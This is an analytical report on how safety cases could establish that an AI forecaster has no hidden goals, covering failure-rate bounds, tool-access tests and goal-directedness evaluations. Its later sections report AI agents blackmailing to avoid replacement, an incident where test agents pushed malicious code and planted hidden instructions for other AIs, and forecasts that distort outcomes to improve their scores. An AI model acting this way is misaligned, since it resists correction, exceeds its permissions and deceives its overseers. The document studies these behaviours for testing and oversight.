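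Suppose a hidden goal would show itself at random, with the same small probability *p* on each query. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. An assessor who has seen no failures in *n* queries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

If a million queries produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. The true rate might be zero, but the evidence is also compatible with 3,000 failures in the next billion queries, which a popular AI system could receive. For the forecaster, a year of 10,000 clean answers gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. About three of the next year's answers could therefore be chosen for their effects, and whether that is tolerable depends on which answers they are.

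The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor catches only one bad answer in ten, the bound rises to 30/*n*, or 3 in 1,000 for the forecaster. Forecasts are particularly hard to audit because a single outcome can almost never prove one wrong. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that admissions will pass the threshold, when the data support 0.2. Admissions passing the threshold would be three times as probable under the distorted forecast as under the accurate one, and admissions staying below it would be half as probable, so neither outcome would be strong evidence that the model had distorted its forecast.

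Persistent distortion is easier to catch than a single distorted forecast. If 400 independent events are each correctly given a 20% chance, about 80 should occur, with a standard deviation of 8, so 110 would be suspicious. To check one important forecast, the agency needs another method, such as comparing it with a simple statistical model's forecast from the same data. An auditor who has only the log and the outcomes can report that nothing looked wrong, but can't conclude that every answer was honest.

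### Why the next query may not resemble the last

The 3/*n* bound assumes that queries are independent and drawn from the same conditions as future ones. The forecaster's 10,000 questions hardly meet that assumption, because most questions in a given week draw on the same hospital figures. They might amount to only 52 independent trials a year, which would raise the bound from 0.03% to about 5.6%. If the agency needs to know how the model behaves in a severe winter, and the log covers only one mild winter, the log contains no relevant trials.

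New users, prompts or tools cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, emphasise that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They found no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment places on software. An engineer can test a beam with much more than its normal load and infer that it will hold lighter loads. There is no comparable scale for ranking the stress of analysts' questions against that of journalists' questions, or the stress of a text box against that of a web connection.

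Goal-directed systems violate the assumption more seriously, because their failures can depend on what is at stake. An ordinary bug in the forecaster might appear in any week, but a preference for staying in use would affect its answers when renewal was in doubt. If the agency renews the contract every three years, a year's log may contain no such occasion. The forecaster could therefore answer all 10,000 logged queries without failing and still be almost certain to fail when renewal is in doubt.

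A system capable of planning could also deliberately hold back until it had more influence. The 3/*n* formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that failures occur by chance. Tests have a related problem if the model can recognise them. A deployment record can also mislead without deliberate concealment. If a model distorts its answers only when large sums of money depend on them, its log will show no failures until someone asks it that kind of question.

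Deploying more copies of a model doesn't make the observations independent either. If a hundred agencies use the same model, their combined log is a hundred times as long and covers more situations, which makes it stronger evidence. But all the copies have the same weights, so they may all fail together under a condition that none of the agencies has encountered.

### What engineers found about very low failure rates

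Software engineers ran into these limits long before AI safety cases existed. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could ever show that a program meets such a standard.

They imagine an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After one failure-free year, the observer should expect even odds of a second and only a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. To have even odds of another 10^9 failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen 10^9 of them. A better-informed observer can start with more confidence, but most of the final confidence then comes from that starting belief rather than from the test. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude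 after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

A developer's good record provides only limited support for this initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer with no prior view of a method sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose last eight models were all free of goals could therefore claim a 90% probability that the ninth will be too. Even this figure depends on the ninth model being the same kind of product as the others, and on someone having had a way to verify that the first eight were free of goals.

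Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce new faults, and they see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining is a very large repair. If the developer retrains the forecaster every spring, last winter's log comes from a different model, and the safety case needs an argument that the evidence still applies.

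Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, for a 10^−9 probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, the expected time to the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which applies to the forecaster. If a system receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly, a short test can cover many years of use. At one second per question, a computer could put three million questions to the forecaster in about 35 days, and finding no failures would bound the failure rate at one in a million. The developer would still have to write three million realistic questions and know the honest answer to each. Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program. The result would also be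 evidence from a test, so it would lack the main advantage of evidence from use.

Another way to stretch limited evidence is to take a majority vote among three different models. If each fails once in a million queries and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same query only about three times in 10^12. But Butler and Finelli show why independence can't be assumed. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three forecasting models trained on similar data might likewise share a flaw or a goal.

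These results rule out proof of extremely low failure rates but still allow more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can often predict moderate reliability accurately. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

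How low the bound must be depends on the objective of the safety case. A bound of 3 in 10,000 may be enough for a forecaster whose worst answer wastes some antivirals. Buhl and colleagues give an example with a limit of one in ten million per year. Supporting that limit at 95% confidence from operating history alone would take about 30 million system-years without an incident.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They also conclude that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, because 10^9 hours of testing would take about 115,000 years. Strong prior confidence in a system can improve on this by roughly a factor of ten, but that confidence must rest on a thorough understanding of the system's behavior, which they judge infeasible for AI. If they are right, a developer with only a short log would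 struggle to justify the strong prior needed to supplement it.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), by the same two researchers, urges developers to focus more on "safe use of AI" and less on "safe AI". The health agency could follow this advice by having an epidemiologist review any forecast that differs by more than 0.2 from that of a simple statistical model. The review would catch a forecast of 0.6 where the simple model predicts 0.2, whether a goal or a bug caused the difference. The review would make the deployed system safer but provide no evidence that the model is non-agentic.

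### A year of clean logs

A year in which nothing looked wrong gives the forecaster's developer considerable evidence for claim (a). If the users, questions and permissions stay the same, the log supports the prediction that visibly distorted answers will remain rare. The safety case should state the bound on the failure rate, how many independent trials it assumes, and how an auditor would have recognised a failure.

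With little extra work, the agency can make next year's log more informative by marking the occasions when an honest answer might have hurt the forecaster's prospects, such as questions asked during a contract review. These are the entries for which the two explanations could predict different answers. There will be few of them, and the developer should report them separately. Twelve clean entries, if they are independent, give an upper bound of about 22%. That is a far weaker bound than 3 in 10,000, but it is much closer to what the agency needs to know.

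For claim (b), the log covers only one of the eight combinations of tools, the one with web search, memory and the code interpreter all off. The developer needs evidence from the other seven, or a reason to think that the tools make no difference.

Claim (c) is that the model has no latent goals. The clean year rules out only goals that the model would have pursued strongly or clumsily enough to be noticed during routine forecasting. A second ordinary year would add little evidence about other goals.

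## When a system is given new tools, is it still the same system?

Suppose the health agency decides to let its flu forecaster search the web. The model's weights stay the same, but the agency's year of clean logs comes from a time when the forecaster could not look anything up. Before switching search on, the agency could run an expanded-affordance test, in which testers give a copy of the forecaster web access, and perhaps email and a budget, and look for goal-directed behaviour.

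If the copy starts emailing officials to get its contract renewed, the forecaster may have had that goal all winter without any opportunity to act on it, which would refute claim (c), that the model has no latent goals. Or the testers may have built a new system with a goal the forecaster never had. In that case, the result would not refute claim (c), but it might refute claim (b), which covers the whole deployed system within a stated envelope.

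### Goals as dispositions

A glass is fragile even if it is never dropped. Fragility is a disposition, a property that concerns what an object would do under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

Goals can also be understood as dispositions. If the forecaster would start choosing its answers for their effects once it had email, it already has that disposition without email. Claim (b) is that the system has no such dispositions within the envelope, and claim (c) is that the model has none under any tools or stakes. Logs provide little evidence about a disposition whose triggering conditions never arose, which is the main reason to run expanded-affordance tests.

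These tests would be easy to interpret if the simple conditional analysis of dispositions were correct. On that analysis, which Lewis (1997) rejects in *Finkish Dispositions*, something is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent that stimulus. Whatever the forecaster did with email would then be what it had been disposed to do all along. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar definition of an AI capability, on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

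### How a test can mislead

Philosophers have found cases in which the test creates, removes, hides or imitates a disposition. Their cases involve wires, glasses and dishes, and the forecaster examples below are only illustrations.

The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device called an electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. It senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live, so the wire conducts electricity when touched even though it was dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, cutting off a live wire at the moment of contact. Similarly, suppose the developer's software sends every request that involves tools to a second version of the model, trained for tool use. A test that gives the system email would then examine only the second version. The test would miss the problem if only the original forecaster slants its answers, and if only the second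 version has a goal, the testers may wrongly attribute that goal to the original.

Masks work differently, because the disposition remains but something blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. The forecaster's scaffold might contain a filter that deletes any email mentioning the contract. The model could write to the official who decides on renewal every day of the test, and an assessor who read only the sent mail would see nothing. (A model that behaved well because it recognised the test would have a mask of its own, inside the model.)

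An example of a mimic is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck even though it isn't fragile. The scaffold that chooses among three public messages may be an AI counterpart, since the system pursues an outcome while the model may only be estimating probabilities.

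Lewis revises the analysis to handle finks, which are cases where the test itself would change the disposition being tested. On his version, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with the blow to break the glass if the glass kept that property for long enough. Testers of AI systems can check unusually easily whether the model stayed the same, because the weights are a file and comparing checksums before and after the test would confirm that the same model ran throughout.

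Masks are harder to deal with. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* argues that Lewis's version fails to solve them and proposes a further change. Gebharter's *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) maintains that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples. Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis by describing the conditions more carefully. In their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Whichever philosopher is right, a safety case could adopt this practice by reporting separately what the forecaster does with email and the filter, and what it does with email alone. The first result supports a claim about an envelope that includes the filter, while the second is better evidence about the model.

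Manley and Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass still counts as fragile if a fink or mask would stop it from breaking in one case, because it would break in most of the others. Testers do something similar when they try a model in many scenarios. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) argues that one demonstration proves a system can do something dangerous, but measuring its tendency to do so requires a representative sample of settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a good way to measure proportions of infinitely many possible cases. Testers face the same difficulty, since a forecaster that misbehaves in 2% of one team's scenarios might misbehave in 30% of another's. They can still run two models through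 the same scenarios to see which is worse on that set.

### What a new tool changes

Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother. On this view, when the agency connects web search to the forecaster, the deployed system gains new dispositions but the weights do not.

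Other philosophers accept that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. A key can lose its power to open a particular front door when the owner changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. A system's disposition to pursue goals if connected to one agency's email might also depend on its surroundings, so a tester at another agency could get a different result from the same weights.

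Sharkey and colleagues offer more practical terms for what a tool changes. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. In their example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers on its own could do so by browsing to an online calculator. Adding an affordance extends the contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves the absolute ones unchanged.

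Sharkey and colleagues treat a new prompt differently from a new tool. They count standing prompts and databases of reference text as part of the AI system, so changing them changes the system's absolute capabilities even when the weights stay the same. This complicates tests because tools often come with prompts that explain how to use them. An engineer who adds web search to the forecaster may also add a page of instructions, and a line such as "keep searching until you have solved the user's problem" gives the forecaster a goal. To find out which change altered the behaviour, testers would have to add web search and the instructions separately.

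The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) distinguishes a system's affordances from its permissions, the actions it has authority to take. A system might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not publish them. Small additions can matter a great deal. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or extend its privileges.

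They also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions. If an analyst can enable the forecaster's email with one click, the forecaster might manipulate the analyst into doing so. The agency should then either test the forecaster with email on or remove the button.

### Does the test create the agent it finds?

The main objection to expanded-affordance tests is that they may create the goals they are meant to detect. With a loop, email access and one instruction, code could repeatedly prompt the forecaster to predict what an official who wanted admissions below 300 would do next, and carry out each answer. The forecaster may only be making predictions, but an observer would see a system pursuing a target and adapting to setbacks.

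Almost any model that predicts people well would behave this way in such a loop, so the result is weak evidence about the particular model. Suppose a model without goals would appear goal-directed in 95% of these tests and a model with latent goals in 99%. An assessor who started with a 10% probability that the forecaster had latent goals should raise it only to about 10.4% after seeing the forecaster pursue the target.

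LawZero accepts that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system" (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). Its design puts any agency that a product needs in scaffold code that auditors can read. Goal-directed behaviour by the whole system would therefore not refute LawZero's claim about the predictor.

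Lewis's analysis helps make the objection precise, because the answer depends on what counts as the stimulus. A good predictor of people may well be disposed to act out a goal when given both tools and a goal, but that doesn't imply it is disposed to pursue a goal when given only tools. Only the second disposition would count against the defensible version of claim (c), that the model has no goals of its own, and a test that supplies both tools and a goal can't establish the second disposition.

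Users will add loops, tools and instructions whether or not the developer does, and the safety of the whole system depends on how it behaves with those additions. The resulting agent can harm people even if its goal came from the scaffold. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to give capable systems wider affordances and permissions.

Lewis's example of HIV supports this reply. In his slightly simplified account, HIV weakens the body's defences and other infections then kill the person, but we still call it a lethal virus. "Lethal" covers deaths by any route, whereas "fragile" requires a thing to break in a particular way, which is why the styrofoam dish doesn't qualify. Goal-directedness should work like lethality for claim (b), where any route from the deployed system to goal-directed behaviour counts, and like fragility for claim (c), where the goal has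 to come from the model.

The objection therefore holds for claim (c) when a test supplies the goal, but not for claim (b) if the envelope allows users to supply one. The reply can't extend to every agent that someone could build from a component, because almost no capable predictor could then pass. A developer can't promise that nobody will ever build an agent from the forecaster, but the agency can check that its own deployment contains no such loop.

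### Which changes are relevant?

A change is relevant to a safety claim if it could happen while people are relying on that claim. For the agency, such changes include every tool its staff can switch on, every instruction an analyst can type and every permission the forecaster could persuade someone to grant. All of these bear on claim (b) unless the envelope excludes them and something enforces the exclusion. They matter less for claim (a), which covers only the present configuration.

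Outsiders can make changes too. A contractor might write a script that reads forecasts from the web form and acts on them, or a thief might copy the weights. If the envelope names the agency's analysts as the only users, the safety case needs evidence that access controls keep everyone else out. A developer who publishes the weights has no such controls, so even after establishing (c) it would need a separate argument about the systems other people build, perhaps that the model is not capable enough to be turned into a dangerous agent.

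Retraining changes the weights themselves. An engineer with enough examples of goal-seeking could probably train almost any capable model to seek goals, so claim (c) should cover one fixed set of weights rather than all possible further training. Lewis discusses a glass that has one of the two properties needed for breaking and would gain the other if struck. The property it already has would help cause the break, but the unstruck glass is not fragile. Similarly, a forecaster may already have the skill to plan but acquire a goal only during retraining.

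Retraining can still provide evidence about the original model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, as a way to search for harmful dormant capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may give an approximate upper bound on the capabilities that prompting alone could bring out. Inferring a dormant goal this way is riskier than inferring a capability, because the training could have introduced the goal. If fifty examples of how to format a search query made the forecaster favour its own contract, the tendency could plausibly have been there already, since none of the examples concerned contracts. If the examples showed salespeople winning renewals, the training would be a better explanation.

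The amount of retraining is a poor guide to how much a system has changed. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that greatly improved a language model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of the computation used to train it originally. Even light retraining could therefore make earlier logs of the system's behavior out of date.

### Telling supplied goals from unexplained steering

When a test does find goal-directed behaviour, the assessor needs to know where the goal came from. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, tools, instructions and memory, each of which the assessor can check. The instructions may state a goal outright. The memory may contain one from an earlier task, and a web page returned by the search tool may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The scaffold can also supply a goal without stating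 it. If it samples five answers from the forecaster and shows the analyst the one past users would have rated highest, the system selects for pleasing answers even if the model doesn't.

A goal from any of these places is a supplied goal. Steering is unexplained when the model's outputs consistently shift towards an outcome and neither the prompt nor the scaffold accounts for the shift. A supplied goal and unexplained steering can look identical in a single run. Suppose the official reviewing the forecaster's contract dislikes alarming forecasts, and the forecaster gives 0.14 where the data support 0.20. The cause might be the instruction "keep the client satisfied" in the prompt, or a preference stored in the weights.

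Testers could separate these explanations by keeping the weights, tools and memory fixed and asking the same question about the same hospital figures in four conditions, with and without that line and with and without a contract review. The table gives invented results for three possible explanations.

| Explanation | No line, no review | No line, review | Line, no review | Line, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
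| No steering | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Supplied goal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Unexplained steering | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The second column of numbers is the most informative. If the contract review lowers the forecast even when nothing in the prompt or scaffold favours pleasing the client, the supplied line can't be the cause. This works only if the stakes are irrelevant to the question. A contract review has no effect on next week's flu admissions, so an honest forecast should ignore it. A planned vaccination campaign would be unsuitable because it could change the number of admissions.

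This comparison avoids a problem that made the logs hard to audit, because the testers compare the forecaster with itself and don't need to know the honest answer. Suppose they write 100 versions of the question for each condition, and the answers in each condition have a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between the two conditions' averages then has a standard error of about 0.007, so the testers would probably notice a shift as small as 0.02.

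A shift without the line would still not prove that the model has a goal of its own, because mentioning a review might lead the model to imitate the nervous consultants in its training text. Testers could check this by conveying the stakes in different ways, such as an email thread, a budget table or a calendar entry. They could also test whether the forecaster protects its contract by other means, such as criticising a rival product. Imitation is a good explanation if the steering appears with only one wording, but a goal becomes more plausible if it appears in many forms and always favours renewal, for the reason Bennett gave about animals seeking food.

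Testers could also replace the line with its opposite, "report bad news bluntly even if the client objects". Steering caused by the original line should then disappear, while a preference in the weights might persist. Another test is to put a different model into the same scaffold. If both models shade their forecasts, the scaffold is a likely cause, although models trained on similar text might share the habit. If only the forecaster does it, the cause is probably in its weights.

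If a goal comes from the prompt or scaffold, the agency can remove it by deleting a line of the prompt or changing the scaffold, and then repeat the test. Steering that comes from the weights would remain after those changes and could appear in any other product that uses the same model.

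## What do tests with new tools, more autonomy or higher stakes find?

The best-known tests that give AI models more ways to act involve agents. In July 2026, models being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to trick strangers into running malicious code because that might have helped them solve an exercise. Such results are only indirect evidence about the health agency's flu forecaster, which has no tools. To learn whether new ways to act would lead the forecaster to choose answers for their effects, the agency needs a test designed for it.

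### Designing a test that could find a goal

Suppose the agency wants to test three changes: giving the forecaster email access, letting it run unattended for a week, and telling it that a contract review is under way. The simplest design starts from a baseline and adds one change at a time. If 400 runs are split evenly over the four conditions, and the forecasts vary as much as in the earlier contract-review example, each comparison with the baseline has a standard error of about 0.007.

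That design would miss a goal that shows only when two changes are made together. For example, a forecaster might have no reason to write to officials until its contract is in doubt, and no way to write to them without email. Testers can check for such goals by running all eight combinations of changes 50 times each. They can still isolate the effect of each change, because every combination can be compared with one that differs only in that change. The estimate for each change also uses all 400 runs, which lowers the standard error to 0.005.

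Each change needs a matched control, because almost any added text can alter a model's answers. For the contract review, the control could be a message of the same length and tone about a review of the agency's cleaning contract. If both messages lower the forecasts, the forecaster is reacting to talk of reviews rather than to its own prospects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals, although it coped well with changes that didn't affect the difficulty of its task. For the unattended week, the control is the same series of questions with the memory wiped after each one, which separates the effect of running longer from the effect of accumulated notes.

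That study also warns that an agent may consistently fail because it lacks the ability, not the goal. Before drawing conclusions from a week without unprompted persuasive emails, testers should therefore instruct the forecaster to win the renewal and see how well it does. If it can't write a persuasive email on request, the absence of unprompted ones shows only that this version lacks the ability, which the next version may have.

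Including a system known to have a goal would also help, much as a laboratory runs a sample known to contain a virus alongside its patients' samples. This is a suggestion, not an accepted standard. Engineers could train several copies of the forecaster to favour renewal and give them to the testers unlabelled. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that the real forecaster has such a goal, and the test wrongly flags 5% of goal-free models. If the test catches 90% of the planted goals, a clean result lowers the assessor's probability to about 1.2%. If it catches only 20%, a clean result lowers it only to about 8.6%.

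Planted goals are probably cruder than any that training produces by accident, so the catch rate may overstate how often the testers would detect an accidental goal. The engineers could reduce this problem by planting goals of different strengths, in copies that skew their forecasts by 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01. The testers would then know roughly how small a skew they can detect.

### How much of its ability does a model use?

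Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal given in the prompt. This offers a way to tell whether a model does badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use it. The score is the model's improvement over random choices, divided by the improvement it would achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

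One of the tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. When there are four blocks to choose from, with heights drawn uniformly from 5 to 10 cm, a random pair has an average total height of 15 cm, and the tallest pair 17 cm. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. For a 9 cm block, a single reading is off by about 0.9 cm and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm.

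Everitt and colleagues record the model's errors in a separate task, where it estimates the height of one block. They then simulate 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If the simulated towers averaged 16.8 cm and the model's own averaged 16.2 cm (both figures are invented), the model would have gained 1.2 cm over chance out of a possible 1.8 cm, for a score of 0.67.

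In the second task, the model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. The third task adds building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the work. The last task combines all of this with unknown heights. In March and April 2025, the team ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on these tasks, 30 times each with three, four and five blocks.

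Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and none clearly reached a score of 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its measured ability predicted.

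The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model itself.

The score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a developer who cites a low score has not shown that the model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught the models to keep their outputs short or to finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that stops after one reading may be weakly directed towards the tower task, or it may be pursuing the goal of a short output very effectively. Similarly, a forecaster that made little effort at a task the agency gave it might still be strongly directed towards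 keeping its contract.

A high score would not refute claim (c), that the model has no goals of its own, because the prompt supplied the goal. The scores are more relevant to claim (b), about the deployed system within a named envelope. If the envelope lets analysts type in goals, the agency should know how persistently the system would pursue them. The published scores are also old, and there seems to be no public rerun on models from 2026. The team left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

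The agency could adapt the formula to a goal that nobody has given the forecaster. Testers would build a simulated official who reads the forecaster's reports and decides whether to renew. Suppose the official renews 50% of the time after reading neutral reports, and 80% of the time when the testers have told the forecaster to win the renewal. If the official renews 51% of the time when the forecaster has no such instruction, it is using 1/30 of its ability and scores 0.03. A renewal rate of 65% would give a score of 0.5, which would be hard to explain without a goal or a strong habit of flattery.

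To measure a difference of one percentage point with a standard error of one point, this version would need about 5,000 simulated reviews in each condition. The score also becomes unreliable for a weak model. If the forecaster could raise the renewal rate only to 52% when told to, a chance difference of one point would produce a score of 0.5.

### Threatening an agent with replacement

The most famous test with higher stakes is the study of "agentic misalignment" that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) explains that models had access to a fictional company's emails and found in them plans to replace the models or plans that conflicted with their goals. In many cases the model acted against the company to defend its earlier goal, and it sometimes resorted to simulated blackmail.

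Such behaviour would count against claim (b) for any system whose envelope included email, an assigned goal and news of its own replacement. It is weaker evidence about claim (c), because the agents were defending a goal they had been given in deployment. To use such a scenario to test whether a model has a goal of its own, an assessor would have to remove the assigned goal but keep the threat.

The scenarios have quickly become outdated. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning, reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on four newer models. No model carried out the harmful action in either scenario. A length limit cut off some answers to the blackmail scenario, but in each of those the model had already rejected blackmail in its reasoning.

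The researchers had decided before the experiment that if no model misbehaved under ordinary prompting, they would report that the scenarios could not measure their method, and would not count the result as evidence against it. They think the models didn't misbehave because developers now train them to refuse these well-known scenarios, and that a real test needs harder and less public ones. It is also possible that the newer models are better behaved in general, or that they recognise the scenarios as tests. The replication can't distinguish between these explanations.

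Passing the 2025 scenarios therefore shows little about how a model would react to unfamiliar stakes. *I must delete the evidence* reports AI agents that explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime, so a model that refuses blackmail in a well-known scenario may still behave badly in others. To test the forecaster, an outside assessor could write new scenarios and keep them private until the test, including matched versions in which a product other than the forecaster faces replacement.

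### What agents did with the open internet

More recent evidence comes from a test meant to measure models' cybersecurity skills, not their goals. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), staff ran a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous requests.

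Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI has found no resulting harm.

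| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs included such actions. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's general rate of misbehaviour, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort. For the same reason, the 44 clean runs of the other models are weaker evidence than 44 independent runs would be.

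The test also lacked controls that would show what caused the behaviour. All the runs had internet access and no classifiers, so nobody can compare them with runs that had only one of these conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. That can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting real people, and it is still unsure how far they believed the situation was fictional.

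AISI's main explanation is that the agents did these things to complete their assigned task. Their goal was therefore supplied, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone to achieve it. A developer who had made claim (b) for an envelope with a hard task and open internet access would now have to withdraw it. The incident bears less on claim (c), because it doesn't show that the models would pursue anything without a task.

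These models were also running as agents, and nobody had presented them as anything else. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) proposes that training caused this summer's incidents by rewarding models, through trial and error, for completing tasks in the outside world. If that is right, a predictor trained without such rewards might behave differently with the same tools. The July runs didn't test this, because none of the seven models was such a predictor.

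The incident also suggests that testing the forecaster with real email could itself be dangerous. AISI now intends to justify internet access case by case, watch evaluations as they run and check that each task has a legitimate solution. The agency could avoid most of the danger by using simulated officials and a mail server with no outside connection, though the test would be less realistic.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

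When people act on a forecast, they can change the outcome it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. Testers can ask for forecasts whose publication changes the outcome and check whether the answers favour forecasts that help make themselves come true. This test suits the forecaster much better than giving it an email account. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a simple version, telling the model that people will try to do whatever it says. It also suggests telling the model that printing a string of nonsense would alter its computer in its favour, and seeing whether it prints the string.

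A numerical version needs a rule for how the public reacts. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a system to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Under their rule, if the public saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast.

Suppose that the probability of flu admissions passing 400 next week is 0.20 if nobody sees a forecast. Suppose also that a published forecast changes this probability by the same rule, because worried people go to hospital. If the agency publishes *p*, the probability becomes 0.14 + 0.6*p*. The table compares three forecasts the model might give. The penalty is the logarithmic one from ordinary training, averaged over the two outcomes.

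| Published forecast | Probability after publication | Average penalty | Reason for giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.58 | It is correct if nobody reads it |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | It is correct once people have read it |
| 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.54 | It has the lowest average penalty |

The forecast with the best average score is wrong. Publishing 0.08 would keep people calm and make the week easier to predict, which would raise the forecaster's score more than the error would lower it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) draws the same distinction between a prediction that maximises the expected score and one that matches the forecaster's beliefs after making it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds that scoring performative predictions in the usual way rewards a predictor for making outcomes more extreme.

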